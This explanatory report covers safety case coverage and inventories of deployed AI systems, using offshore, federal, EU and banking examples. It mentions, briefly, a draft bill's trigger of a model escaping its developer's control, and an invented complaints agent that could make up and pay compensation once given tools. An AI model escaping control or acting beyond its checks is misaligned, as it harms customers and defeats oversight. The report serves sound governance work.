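# Completeness of safety case coverage and inventories of deployed AI systems

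## What a safety case is and what complete coverage means

A safety case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, eight years after the Windscale fire. Other industries followed, mostly after disasters of their own: offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham derailment, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* that detailed design rules tend to lag behind an industry that changes quickly, so the regulator sets a goal instead, and whoever builds or runs the system has to show how it meets that goal. In the last few years, researchers and developers have proposed safety cases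 for AI.

An organisation may write excellent safety cases for some of its AI systems and still run others that have none. The excellent safety cases do not protect people exposed to those other systems. Completeness of coverage is the extent to which an organisation has assessed the systems that need it. To measure this, the organisation has to know which of its AI systems need a safety case or some lighter review (any assessment that a rule requires before or during use), whether it has found them all, and how many it has assessed.

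### What goes into a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. A safety case's author claims that the system meets an objective, namely that it does not pose an unacceptable risk. The evidence consists of test results, analyses and records. The argument explains why this evidence is enough to support the claim, which distinguishes a safety case from a folder of test reports or a checklist of good practice. Readers assume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. The scope is the use and setting for which the argument holds.

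Habli and colleagues use the example of a program that recommends treatment for sepsis in an intensive care unit. One hazard is that the program recommends a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for a patient whose blood pressure is already high. A much shortened, invented safety case might run as follows.

- Claim: the program does not add an unacceptable risk of harm from wrong vasopressor advice.
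- Argument: the developers penalised that recommendation in training, the program now rarely makes it, and a doctor who sees the patient's blood pressure beside the advice will catch most of what remains.
- Evidence: results on past patients from the unit, and a trial of how often its doctors overrule bad advice.
- Use and setting: adult patients, this unit, this version of the program, a doctor confirming every dose.

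If the program is used on a general ward at night, where a tired junior might follow its advice unchecked, the test results are the same but the safety argument fails. The safety case therefore applies to a system in a particular context, not to the product alone. Habli and colleagues apply the same reasoning to general-purpose models. A model that can explain how to make a pathogen leads to harm only through someone with hostile intent and the means to use the explanation, so an assessor has to examine the context as well as the model.

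Offshore safety cases define their setting strictly. The UK Government's *Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* required operators to supply, among other particulars, a scale plan of a fixed installation's location and the maximum number of people on board. One company complained about having to write separate cases for installations of identical design, according to *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. For AI the setting can be far wider. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case for a model that anyone with a free online account can use for any purpose. The scope is still limited, because the case allows only for a year of expected improvement in the tools and prompts around the model and for some further training. Once the developer has used up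 that allowance, it must write a new case.

Safety cases are widely used, but it is less certain that they make systems safer. Habli and colleagues concede that industries adopt them on face validity more than on conclusive evidence, and the review after the loss of an RAF Nimrod in 2006 showed how they can become a paperwork exercise. Figures from the offshore industry are encouraging but uncertain. HSE added up the risk estimates in the operators' own safety cases for thirteen installations and found that expected deaths would fall from 4 to 1.19 a year if the operators carried out the planned work. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the fall, and HSE thought it unlikely that the regulations alone explained it. The same uncertainty applies to coverage figures, because they count safety cases rather than the harm those cases prevent.

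### Two ratios

An inventory is an organisation's list of its systems, with an owner, a use and a review status for each. The unit to count is the deployment, meaning one system used by one organisation for one purpose, so the same product in ten hospitals is ten deployments. A deployment is in scope if the applicable rule requires it to have a safety case or other review. A safety case is valid if it matches the system as it runs now and has any approval the rule requires.

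Reported coverage = systems with a valid safety case ÷ systems that the inventory shows as in scope

True coverage = systems with a valid safety case ÷ all in-scope systems in operation, listed or not

Suppose a hospital group runs 200 in-scope deployments and has 80 of them on its inventory. Staff have wrongly marked 30 of the 80 as too minor to need a case. The other 50 all have valid ones. Reported coverage is 50 out of 50, or 100%, and true coverage is 50 out of 200, or 25%. Nobody need have lied to produce the first number. The two are related by a simple product:

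True coverage = reported coverage × (in-scope systems that the inventory shows as in scope ÷ all in-scope systems in operation)

The group can calculate reported coverage from its own records, but not the bracketed share, which depends on systems it has missed or misclassified. The group also has an incentive not to look for unlisted systems. If it finds 50 of them and lists them as in scope, its reported coverage drops to 50% and it looks worse, even though true coverage is still 25%.

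The ratios are based on the number of systems rather than documents, because one document sometimes covers several systems. According to Hansard, a British minister told Parliament in 1993 that HSE had originally expected to cover 221 offshore installations but was now expecting only 215 safety cases, some of which covered unmanned platforms linked to a central one.

### Four ways to lack a valid case

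The most obvious way is for the system to be missing from the inventory. A ward team that pastes referral letters into a public chatbot to get summaries has started a deployment, and no purchase order or installation record marks the event. (This example is invented. The published ones all have the peculiarity that somebody found them.)

A system can also be scoped out, which means someone classifies it, rightly or wrongly, so that the requirement no longer applies. The same parliamentary answer contains an example. On 1 December 1993, the day after the deadline for existing installations, the minister reported that HSE had received every case it expected. HSE had not expected a case from one mobile installation that was due to leave British waters before the deadline. The departure was delayed and the installation was still there, but HSE did not ask for a case. That decision may well have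 been sensible for a rig about to leave, but it kept the reported figure at 100%.

A system can also be known and in scope but have no safety case. Offshore, two installations working together needed a further case for the combined operation. HSE had received three of these by March 1995, and one arrived after the work had begun, because of a misunderstanding about the rules.

Lastly, the case may exist but fit an earlier version of the system or another context. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), whose worked example is a government system for evaluating tenders, points out that many AI applications depend on a language model that another company maintains and can update without notice. An agency that relies on such a model may find that an update has made its safety case out of date, even though the agency changed nothing.

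The only gap that reliably lowers reported coverage is a listed, in-scope system with no safety case. Systems that are missing from the inventory or ruled out of scope are not counted in the denominator. An outdated case still counts as coverage until someone compares it with the running system.

### Permission before operation, and self-declaration

Some regimes require a regulator to accept a system's safety case before anyone may operate the system. In others, the operator writes the case, or decides that none is needed, and declares its own compliance, as under the NHS standards for digital systems in England. The difference matters a good deal for finding missing safety cases, as the British offshore regime shows most clearly.

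Explosions and fire wrecked the Piper Alpha platform on 6 July 1988 and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that every offshore installation have a safety case and that the regulator accept it. The resulting regulations came into force on 31 May 1993, when more than 200 installations were already operating. Operators of these installations had until 30 November 1993 to submit a safety case. Baily (1996), in *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*, explains that an existing installation could run without an accepted case until 30 November 1995, provided that its operator had submitted one. After that date, operating without an accepted case was an offence.

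| Date | Position of existing installations |
|---|---|
| 20 September 1993 | Operators have submitted cases for fewer than a quarter |
| 30 November 1993 | Submission deadline; all 215 or 216 cases in, one perhaps a day late |
| 31 March 1995 | HSE has accepted 89 |
| 30 November 1995 | HSE has accepted 225 and refused none |

The September count comes from *Experiences of U.K. safety changes* (Knott, 1993). Ten weeks before the deadline, an outsider could say roughly how many cases were missing. Official sources later differed on whether there were 215 or 216 cases, and on whether one from Norway had arrived late. Such a small disagreement suggests that HSE had a good knowledge of which installations existed.

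The later rows deserve more suspicion. By March 1995 HSE had accepted about 41% of the cases submitted, and was behind its own plan. It then accepted 136 more in eight months and rejected none. It could have been approving cases too easily to meet the deadline. But by March it had raised 588 issues serious enough to threaten acceptance, and the owner of one drilling rig withdrew its case and stopped marketing the rig in Britain. In the limited sample that HSE analysed, though, only about 10% of such issues led to tangible safety improvements; operators settled the rest with clarification or further information. Every installation that stayed had an accepted case by the deadline, but Baily, who worked for HSE on the assessments, acknowledges that many acceptances depended on improvements still to be made.

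When an operator needs the regulator's permission to start, a missing safety case is easy to detect. HSE keeps a record of the cases it has accepted, so an inspector who sees a platform producing oil can check that record. If the platform is not there, the operation is unlawful, whatever the operator believes about its own compliance. Under self-declaration, the regulator has no such record and cannot tell from outside whether an operator has a sound case, has no case, or has privately decided that the rule does not apply. Someone has to ask each operator, and that requires a list of operators.

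The size and nature of the population help just as much. There were a little over 200 installations, all large and each with a known owner. Nearly everyone who worked on them flew out through a few heliports, and researchers surveying the workforce for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) handed out questionnaires at ten of the twelve in regular use. When HSE later reviewed its 2005 regulations, which by then applied only to inland and coastal waters, it could even state that no company still had duties under them. Nobody can yet make a similar statement about chatbots in a hospital. A new AI deployment may need only a login, and there is no physical structure to see.

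Cost is another obstacle to copying the whole regime. HSE's evaluation put the cost of the safety case regulations at roughly £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995, or about £6 million for each existing installation, including physical upgrades. That is tolerable for an oil platform but absurd for a tool that drafts letters, so any scheme for AI has to decide which systems merit a full safety case.

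Permission alone also does little to stop safety cases from going out of date. Baily warns that offshore practice can easily drift from the accepted case, and inspectors had already used their legal powers to make one operator keep a commitment. The current rules, the UK Government's *Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, require the operator to review the case thoroughly at least every five years. Moving a production installation to a new location counts as a material change, so the regulator must accept the revised case before it takes effect. If the regulator suspends a case, the installation must stop operating.

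### How safety cases came to frontier AI

Interest in safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, dates largely from 2024. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces it to two papers, one by Clymer and colleagues and one by Buhl and colleagues, which both cited the record of other industries. The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research agenda that year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind brought them into their safety policies. Feakins and colleagues think that much of the established practice was lost when safety cases were adapted for AI. Engineers in other industries maintain a safety case from the start of development to decommissioning, while the AI versions concentrate on the decision to release. Feakins and colleagues make a comparison with aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions throughout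 development, not because they didn't crash in a test. Starting at release also limits coverage, since the case then leaves out training and any earlier use inside the company.

No American law yet makes a developer wait for a regulator to accept a safety case. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. *United States*, an overview of these rules by the lawyer Jonathan Tam, describes the federal approach as largely voluntary, with several bills pending. Buhl and colleagues explain that a safety framework is a company's policy for all its frontier systems, whereas a safety case concerns one system. A developer can therefore publish a framework without having a safety case for any particular model.

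According to Tam, the pending federal bills would require measures such as independent audits, incident reports and evaluations before deployment, along with ways to suspend or shut down a dangerous system. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises Anthropic's own draft bill, which consists largely of duties to test models, publish safety plans and report incidents. The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model only if a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Under this draft, the government would have to show that a model is dangerous in order to stop it, whereas an oil platform without an accepted safety case must stay shut even if nobody can show anything wrong with it.

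## Deciding which AI systems and uses need a safety case

An organisation can't calculate either coverage ratio until it has a rule for which systems are in scope. The rule has to define what counts as one system, which systems need a safety case, and what kinds of change require that decision to be reviewed.

### What counts as one system

A bank might license one language model for four departments. Marketing uses a chat assistant built on the model to draft newsletters, the complaints team uses the same assistant to draft replies to customers, and the personnel department uses it to summarise job applications. The payments department has separate software that turns the model into an agent, meaning that it can act through tools. It runs three of these agents, one each for sterling, euros and dollars, to correct and resend failed payments.

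The bank requires a safety case for any use of AI that can affect who gets a job or where money goes. So far it has written one, for summarizing job applications.

| Unit of count | Items on the list | Items that need a case | Reported coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Product | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| Deployment | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Agent | 3 | 3 | 0% |

If the bank counts models, it reports full coverage even though nobody has examined the agents that move money. If it counts products, the chat assistant has a safety case, and the coverage figure would not change if the complaints team started using the assistant to decide refunds. If it counts agents, it leaves out the personnel department, because that department's tool only writes summaries. If it counts deployments, it can see most clearly that the payments department still needs a safety case and that the personnel department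 already has one.

Counting uses would also give four here, but if a sister bank set up the same four tools, there would be eight deployments and still four uses. Similar models can present different risks at different banks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which is a reason to count the two banks separately.

The deployment is therefore the best unit to count, and the bank should record the model, the product and any tool permissions for each one. When the supplier changes the model, the bank can find all four deployments that rely on it. The payments agents can share a safety case as long as they differ only in currency. If the dollar agent gets a much higher payment limit, the bank should list it as a separate deployment and check whether the shared safety case still holds.

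Official rules differ in the unit they use. The White House memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), tells American agencies to apply its requirements to each function that relies on AI, not to the whole information system around it. Bank guidance uses the model as its unit. The EU's AI Act uses the system that a provider puts on the market, so one provider's decision can affect hundreds of customers.

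### Three rules in force

These three rules identify systems that need closer review, but none requires a full safety case. Under each rule, someone with a stake in the outcome makes the first decision about whether a system needs that review.

| | US agencies: M-25-21 | EU AI Act: Article 6(3) | US banks: 2026 model guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | An agency official | The system's provider | The bank |
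| Who can check | The agency's chief AI officer; the White House budget office on request | National authorities | Bank examiners, with no power to enforce the guidance itself |
| Record of an exemption | Written notice and a public summary | Written assessment and an entry in an EU database | None specified for a tool that the bank decides is not a model |

Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects, for example, someone's rights, safety or access to a job. The memorandum (2025, full copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy) lists fifteen kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including hiring, medical diagnosis and parole decisions. For a high-impact use, the agency must test the system before deployment, write an impact assessment, have someone outside the development team review it,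 and keep monitoring the system afterwards.

An official can decide that a use on the list is not high-impact. The official must notify the chief AI officer in writing, and that officer can reverse the decision at any time. But nobody outside the project has to approve the exemption, because the independent reviewer examines only the uses that remain high-impact. The memorandum also requires written notice only for the fifteen listed kinds of use, not for other uses that an official considers and judges harmless.

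Whether a use counts as high-impact depends heavily on how agencies interpret "principal basis". Kupor (2026), writing as director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, applied the term to recruitment in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*. In OPM's view, a tool that screens résumés is generally not high-impact if an official reads the underlying application and reaches an independent conclusion. If officials in practice sign off on the tool's output without checking the application, the agency must treat the use as high-impact.

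This is a stricter test than a rule that exempts any tool with a human in charge, but it is hard to check. The same résumé tool can move in or out of scope depending on how carefully officials read the applications, and they will probably read less carefully when they have four hundred of them. An auditor would have to examine hiring files or watch people work to know whether the exemption still holds. An official who reads every application in full also loses much of the time the tool was supposed to save.

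Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, objects to the test itself. He told FedScoop that a tool can strongly influence an outcome without being labelled high-impact (*OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, 2026). He said agencies had often used similar reasoning in their latest AI inventories to exempt tools that did not make the decision directly. His objection is particularly strong for screening, because an official who sees an unfavourable summary first may be influenced by it when reading the application and still honestly record their judgement as independent.

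In the EU, Article 6 of the AI Act treats stand-alone systems as high-risk if their purpose falls within certain sensitive areas, such as recruitment, credit and education. Article 6(3) lets the provider exempt a system in one of these areas if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for a human assessor. Providers cannot exempt systems that profile people. The provider must document its assessment and give it to a national authority on request.

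The duty to register exempted systems is important because an authority can only ask about systems it knows exist. The European Commission tried to remove this duty through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments it proposed in November 2025. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) reports that the attempt failed. Providers must still enter exempted systems in the EU database, although they now have to supply less information. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

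Registration gives authorities a list of exemptions they can choose from when deciding what to check, but no information about how customers use the systems. A provider might reasonably exempt a tool that sorts applications by date and job title, and a customer might then use it to choose interviewees. The customer therefore needs to make its own scope decision rather than rely only on the provider's. It is too early to know how often providers will claim the exemption, because the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) postpones the duties on stand-alone high-risk systems until 2 December 2027.

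American bank regulators replaced their guidance on models in April 2026. According to the consultancy Protiviti (2026), the 2011 version defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into estimates. The new definition covers only "complex" methods, no longer mentions mathematical theories, and excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and most software that follows fixed rules. A footnote in the Federal Reserve text also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

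Under this definition, the bank in the example has nothing to review, because all four of its deployments use a generative model. The guidance therefore excludes even the payments agents, which could do the most damage. The footnote leaves the bank to decide on suitable controls for whatever the guidance excludes, but the regulators describe an inventory of models only as common practice. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also confirms in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that a bank will face no supervisory criticism merely for departing from the guidance.

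In June, CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported, citing unnamed sources, that examiners were asking banks to map their use of AI in areas such as lending and sanctions screening. On 4 November, the OCC issued a framework to help examiners assess generative AI and agents. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026) notes that the framework creates no new requirements for banks. An examiner can therefore ask about the payments agents, but the framework does not require the bank to have listed them beforehand.

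The framework offers a better basis for a scope rule than the April definition. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the framework's example of a simple agent that follows fixed rules and can start transactions, which may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. The April guidance would normally exclude this agent, and M-25-21 also excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. An organisation that writes its own scope rule should start with what a system can do to people, money or equipment, and give much less weight to which technology it uses.

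### Changes that reopen the decision

A scope decision covers a system as it was when the decision was made. M-25-21 defines a "significant modification" as a change to an AI application, or to the conditions of its use, that alters its impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading. This test is sensible, but staff can apply it only once they notice a change. A short list of events that always require a review of the decision is easier for them to follow.

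A new model version should be on the list even if the supplier calls it a minor improvement. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) points to the OCC's concern that a one-off validation may not be enough when updates, prompts or third-party changes alter a system's behaviour. The bank could rerun a fixed set of earlier tests after each update. If the results are similar and the purpose hasn't changed, it can confirm the old decision in a few minutes.

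New access to tools deserves more attention because it can let an AI system act on its own mistakes. While the complaints assistant only drafts replies, an employee can catch an invented promise of compensation. If the assistant can send replies and issue refunds, it may make the promise and pay the customer before anyone has read the reply. The bank should decide again whether the assistant needs a safety case before giving it this access.

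A new group of users can have a similar effect even if the software does not change. Marketing staff may know that the assistant invents product terms, but customers who use it on the bank's website will not. The Federal Reserve guidance recommends that banks consider further analysis when they extend a model beyond its original use. The guidance excludes generative systems, but the same advice makes sense for them.

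An organisation can easily miss an AI feature that a vendor switches on inside software it already has. PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations* summarises a warning from the law firm Polsinelli that vendors can add AI features, replace the underlying model or introduce agents under contracts written before any of these changes. Since the organisation buys nothing new, the people who approve purchases may never hear about the change. Polsinelli recommends that banks catalogue AI features inside third-party products and write contracts that require vendors to give notice of material changes.

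Familiar software should not be automatically exempt. M-25-21 uses a statutory definition of "AI system" that excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as a word processor, but elsewhere the memorandum applies its requirements to AI functions. If a word processor starts summarising job applications, its summaries can mislead a recruiter as easily as those of a specialist product.

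Two further triggers follow from the American rules. M-25-21 exempts pilots of limited scale and duration, so an agency should reassess a pilot when it gains users or passes its end date. Under OPM's reading, a résumé tool comes into scope if officials stop checking its summaries against the applications. Software logs may not show that change, so a manager could pick twenty hiring files every few months and check whether the recorded reasons include anything missing from the AI's summary.

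### How wide to draw the rule

A broad rule gives staff fewer chances to exclude a dangerous system by mistake. They don't have to decide whether a summary was a principal basis for a decision or just one influence on it. It is also harder for them to avoid the work by changing how they describe a system. M-25-21 takes this approach to technical complexity and excludes no AI for being too simple, however small the model.

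The argument for a narrow rule is that reviewers have limited time. Suppose they have 2,000 hours a year and a thorough safety case takes 200, so they can write ten. If the rule covers a hundred deployments, they must either leave ninety without a case or spend only 20 hours on each, which may produce little more than a completed template. Splitting the time evenly would also give the few systems that could seriously hurt someone no more attention than the rest.

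Delay also has drawbacks. OPM's *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* puts the average time to fill a federal job at 87 days, and says agencies' excessive caution about the high-impact standard is holding back tools that might shorten it. This concern is fair, although OPM has an interest in wider adoption. Anex-Ries and OPM's own memorandum both point out that labeling a use high-impact does not prohibit it.

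An organisation can avoid much of this conflict by listing every deployment in its inventory, checking most of them briefly and saving full safety cases for those that could cause serious harm. Federal Reserve guidance for banks takes a similar approach. It suggests that, for models a bank considers immaterial, it may be enough to identify them, monitor their performance and watch for conditions that would make them material.

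The arrangement only works if the organisation also records the systems it has judged out of scope, with the reason. Otherwise a reviewer who finds one later can't tell whether someone decided to exclude it or nobody knew it existed. The reason should be specific enough for the reviewer to check whether it is true. For the bank's marketing department it might read: "Out of scope because an editor reads every newsletter before it goes out, and the assistant has no access to customer data. Reopen if either changes." "Low risk, human in the loop" on its own would be too vague to check.

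Recording decisions to exclude systems can be worth the effort. For example, if a hypothetical organisation with 400 deployments judged 360 of them out of scope and spent 15 minutes recording each decision, the records would take 90 hours, less than half the time for one 200-hour safety case. A second person could then re-examine a random 36 of the records in 18 hours, at half an hour each. If 5% of the original decisions were wrong, 18 systems would be running without a safety case they should have had, and the review would probably find one or two of them.

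Keeping the inventory takes too much time if the organisation demands an entry for every small thing an employee does with a chatbot. Five thousand employees with three uses each would produce 15,000 entries and take 3,750 hours, enough for almost nineteen safety cases. People would soon start pasting in the same sentence, or stop reporting. It is better to write one entry for a group of minor uses, such as editing text in an approved assistant without personal data, and to state the conditions a use must meet to belong to the group. Any use that doesn't meet those conditions, such as having a chatbot read job applications, needs its own entry and its own decision.

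Someone other than the system's owner should decide whether it needs a safety case, or at least check a sample of the owner's decisions. The owner knows the system best but would also have to find 200 hours for a safety case.

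## Building an inventory and keeping it current

The example bank now has a rule for deciding which deployments need a safety case, but it can only apply the rule to deployments it knows about. It therefore first names someone to run an inventory of its deployments. That person collects entries, links each one to its safety case and keeps them up to date as systems change.

One team should run the whole inventory, because the marketing department has no reason to know what the payments department has installed. The managers who use the systems should be responsible for their own entries, since they will probably hear about changes first. *Model risk management principles for banks*, from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, divides the work this way. It makes each model's owner accountable for recording the model and keeping its entry accurate, and a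 senior manager accountable for the overall arrangements.

Assigning the inventory to a post is safer than assigning it to a particular person. The Small Business Administration, a US federal agency, first published an AI inventory in March 2026, although Congress passed a requirement for annual publication in 2022. FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds* notes that the agency's chief information officer changed several times in early 2025. The turnover may have contributed little to the delay, but Congress's auditors recommended written procedures with defined roles, which would remain in place when officials leave.

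### What to record

The table shows an invented record for the bank's application summariser and the failure that each field can expose.

| Field | Entry | Failure it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory number | AI-003 | Two systems sharing one approval |
| Owner | Head of recruitment | A system that nobody looks after |
| Purpose | Summarise job applications; no scores or rankings | Recruiters using it to choose interviewees |
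| Model and version | Licensed language model, version 4.2, since 3 August 2026 | A model change since the safety case |
| Vendor | Outside supplier, contract 1187 | Other deployments that the same supplier's update affects |
| Context | 12 recruiters; British applicants; personal data | New users or new kinds of data |
| Tool permissions | Reads the applications folder; cannot send messages or edit records | Powers that the safety case did not consider |
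| Status | In use since 2 March 2026 | Use before approval, or a "retired" system still running |
| Scope decision and reason | In scope: can affect who gets a job. Risk team, 10 February 2026 | A wrong or unexplained exemption |
| Safety case and date | SC-001, 20 February 2026, for version 4.1 | A missing or outdated safety case |
| Last confirmed | 1 July 2026 | An entry that nobody has checked recently |

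In this record, the safety case covers version 4.1, but the bank has been running version 4.2 since August. The bank shouldn't count this deployment as covered until someone reruns the tests and confirms that the argument still holds. A form that recorded only whether a safety case exists would not have shown the version mismatch.

Each inventory entry has to state the system's purpose specifically enough for somebody to notice when it changes. "Improve recruitment" would still be accurate if a system went from summarising applications to ranking them, or to rejecting half of them automatically.

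The bank should keep its entries for out-of-scope systems, although some American banks may now delete theirs. The consultancy KPMG reads the 2026 guidance's narrower definition of a model as allowing "aggressive inventory de-scoping".

The bank also needs a rule for when to split one inventory entry into two. The PRA's *Model risk management principles for stress testing* treat any variation that needs its own validation and approval as a separate model. The bank could apply the same test to its deployments.

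### How entries arrive

Entries can come from periodic requests to departments, checks when someone buys or launches a system, or signed statements by managers. Some systems go unrecorded under all three methods. The table shows expectations based on how each method works, not measured detection rates.

| What happens at the bank | Request or signed statement | Procurement gate | Deployment gate |
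|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel buys a tool that ranks applicants | If the manager reports it | Yes | If it connects to the bank's systems |
| Developers build a fourth payments agent under the existing licence | If the manager reports it | No | Yes |
| A supplier adds AI to the accounting software | If the manager notices | If the contract requires notice | Usually not |
| An employee pastes customer letters into a free chatbot | If the manager knows | No | No |

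A periodic request is the natural way to start, because it can reach systems that were running before the bank set up any gates. The inventory team sends every department the same form and asks even those that use no AI to reply, so that it can tell them from departments that haven't answered. The request will miss systems that managers don't know about or don't think of as AI, and any that start after the deadline. If 100 managers each spend two hours on the form, the request takes 200 hours, as much as the full safety case in the earlier example.

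A procurement gate adds a few questions to the purchase form and stops the order until the inventory team has created an entry. This takes little work, but it only catches purchases large enough to need approval. In 2025 the General Services Administration, which arranges purchasing for the US government, signed deals with several leading AI companies that offered their models to agencies for a dollar or less, according to FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025). A gate that applied only above a spending threshold would miss orders under those deals, as well as new uses of a model the organisation had already paid for.

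With a deployment gate, the software that moves a program into live use looks up the program's inventory number and stops the launch if the entry is missing or lacks the required approval. The bank can run the same check before it issues the access key that lets a program call a language model. Of the four methods, this is the closest to the offshore rule that an installation may not operate without an accepted safety case.

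Developers can get around the gate by reusing an old number. If they use the newsletter assistant's number to launch an agent that pays refunds, the launch record will look normal. The gate should therefore compare the model and tool permissions in the entry with those in the program. This takes engineering work on every platform the bank uses and will sometimes delay launches. The bank will also need an emergency bypass, which should create a temporary entry with an expiry date so that developers don't use the bypass routinely.

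Attestation means that a manager signs a statement that the department's entries are complete and correct. It gives a named person a reason to check the entries, and it can prompt the manager to report systems they had put off reporting. But a manager can sign honestly without knowing that three people in the department use a chatbot. A manager can also sign without checking if nobody asks how they checked. A better form lists the department's existing entries alongside its software purchases and AI accounts, and asks the manager to explain any that don't match. If 100 managers spend half an hour on this every quarter, it takes another 200 hours a year.

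An organisation with no inventory should probably begin with one request, then build the deployment gate for systems that can act on money, people or equipment. Procurement questions take so little effort that they can start at once. Attestation is most useful later, once managers have a list to correct.

### Linking and refreshing entries

Each inventory entry should include its safety case's identifier, and each safety case should include the system's inventory number, so that the team can check for mismatches in both directions. If an entry has no safety case, the system may be unassessed, and if a safety case has no entry, someone may have assessed and launched a system without listing it.

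The US Department of Transportation goes further and, according to FedScoop, keeps these records together in a mandatory repository, which holds the AI inventory along with decisions about high-impact status, waivers and plans for reducing risk. An organisation can also store its assessments separately from the inventory, as long as both records use the same number for each system.

Some fields can refresh automatically. The launch software can report the current model version, and the personnel system can alert the inventory team when an owner leaves. People have to confirm the purpose and context whenever one of the changes that reopen a scope decision occurs, and again on a fixed date in case everyone missed a change. The bank could stop counting a deployment as covered if its owner hasn't confirmed the entry for six months. Reported coverage would then fall if managers neglected the inventory,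 which would give them a reason to maintain it.

Retired systems need entries too, at least until someone has checked that they are off. The Small Business Administration told auditors that all 21 uses on its 2024 internal list were decommissioned, never deployed or paused as of March 2025. A paused system differs from the others because staff may be able to restart it without a new purchase or launch, so checks at those two stages would miss it.

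### The 2025 federal inventory

US agencies compile their AI inventories mainly in response to an annual request from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. In its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), OMB told agencies to report planned, pilot, running and recently retired uses, including AI built into other software, and to include a use when in doubt. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies were exempt, as was most basic and applied research. Agencies with no AI had to tell OMB and post a public notice.

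Annual requests leave long gaps in which new uses can go unreported. According to FedScoop's *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way*, OMB first set a November deadline, which fell during a government shutdown. The final guidance gave agencies until 22 December 2025 to submit their lists and until 28 January 2026 to publish them. An agency that began a minor use on 23 December might not be asked to report it for about a year, although OMB encouraged agencies to update their public lists sooner. The 2025 inventory listed about 3,600 uses, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

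OMB thought it impractical to collect a separate entry for each everyday commercial tool, so it let agencies certify once that they use AI for any of 20 common purposes, no matter how many of their offices do.

| Kind of work | Uses that agencies may report in consolidated form |
|---|---|
| Office work | Scheduling meetings; tracking time; transcribing or summarising virtual meetings and interviews; sorting email; drafting documents; improving writing; summarising reports; making charts; AI tools in word processors |
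| Communications | Editing images and video; managing social media posts; selecting news |
| Computing | Writing code; searching agency information; managing security controls; sorting help-desk tickets; unlocking devices by face |
| Travel and stores | Planning routes; booking accommodation; identifying items in a storeroom |

The year before, OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) required separate entries for such tools, with a field showing whether a use relied only on commercial or free products. A consolidated entry omits the supplier, the office, the start date and whether the tool handles personal data. If a supplier discovers a dangerous fault in its transcription tool, nobody can use the consolidated list to find the offices that rely on it.

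Each category can also cover uses with very different risks. "Generating code using AI" could mean suggesting a line to a programmer or letting an agent write a whole payment system. OMB still requires a separate entry for any high-impact use, but someone has to recognise the use as high-impact first. An office that transcribes interviews with benefit claimants might see "interview" on the list, tick the box and never ask whether its summaries affect decisions about benefits.

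For uses that get their own entry, OMB asks for the purpose, stage of development, vendor and high-impact classification, but not for the model version or tool permissions. If a high-impact use is fully deployed, the agency also answers multiple-choice questions about testing, impact assessment and independent review. These answers are enough to calculate reported coverage, but they don't include the date or identifier of the impact assessment, so a reader can't tell whether it describes the system now running.

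OMB also dropped a field that could have helped auditors find missing entries. In 2024, agencies had to give the contract identifier for a system developed under contract, but in 2025 they gave the vendor's name instead. With contract identifiers, an auditor could start from spending records and check whether each AI contract had an entry. A vendor's name is much less useful for this check when the same company supplies a dozen systems.

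### Model inventories at banks

Banks usually organise their inventories around validation, which checks whether a model performs as expected and identifies its limits. Validation is narrower than a safety case, but it raises the same problem of matching an assessment to the system in use.

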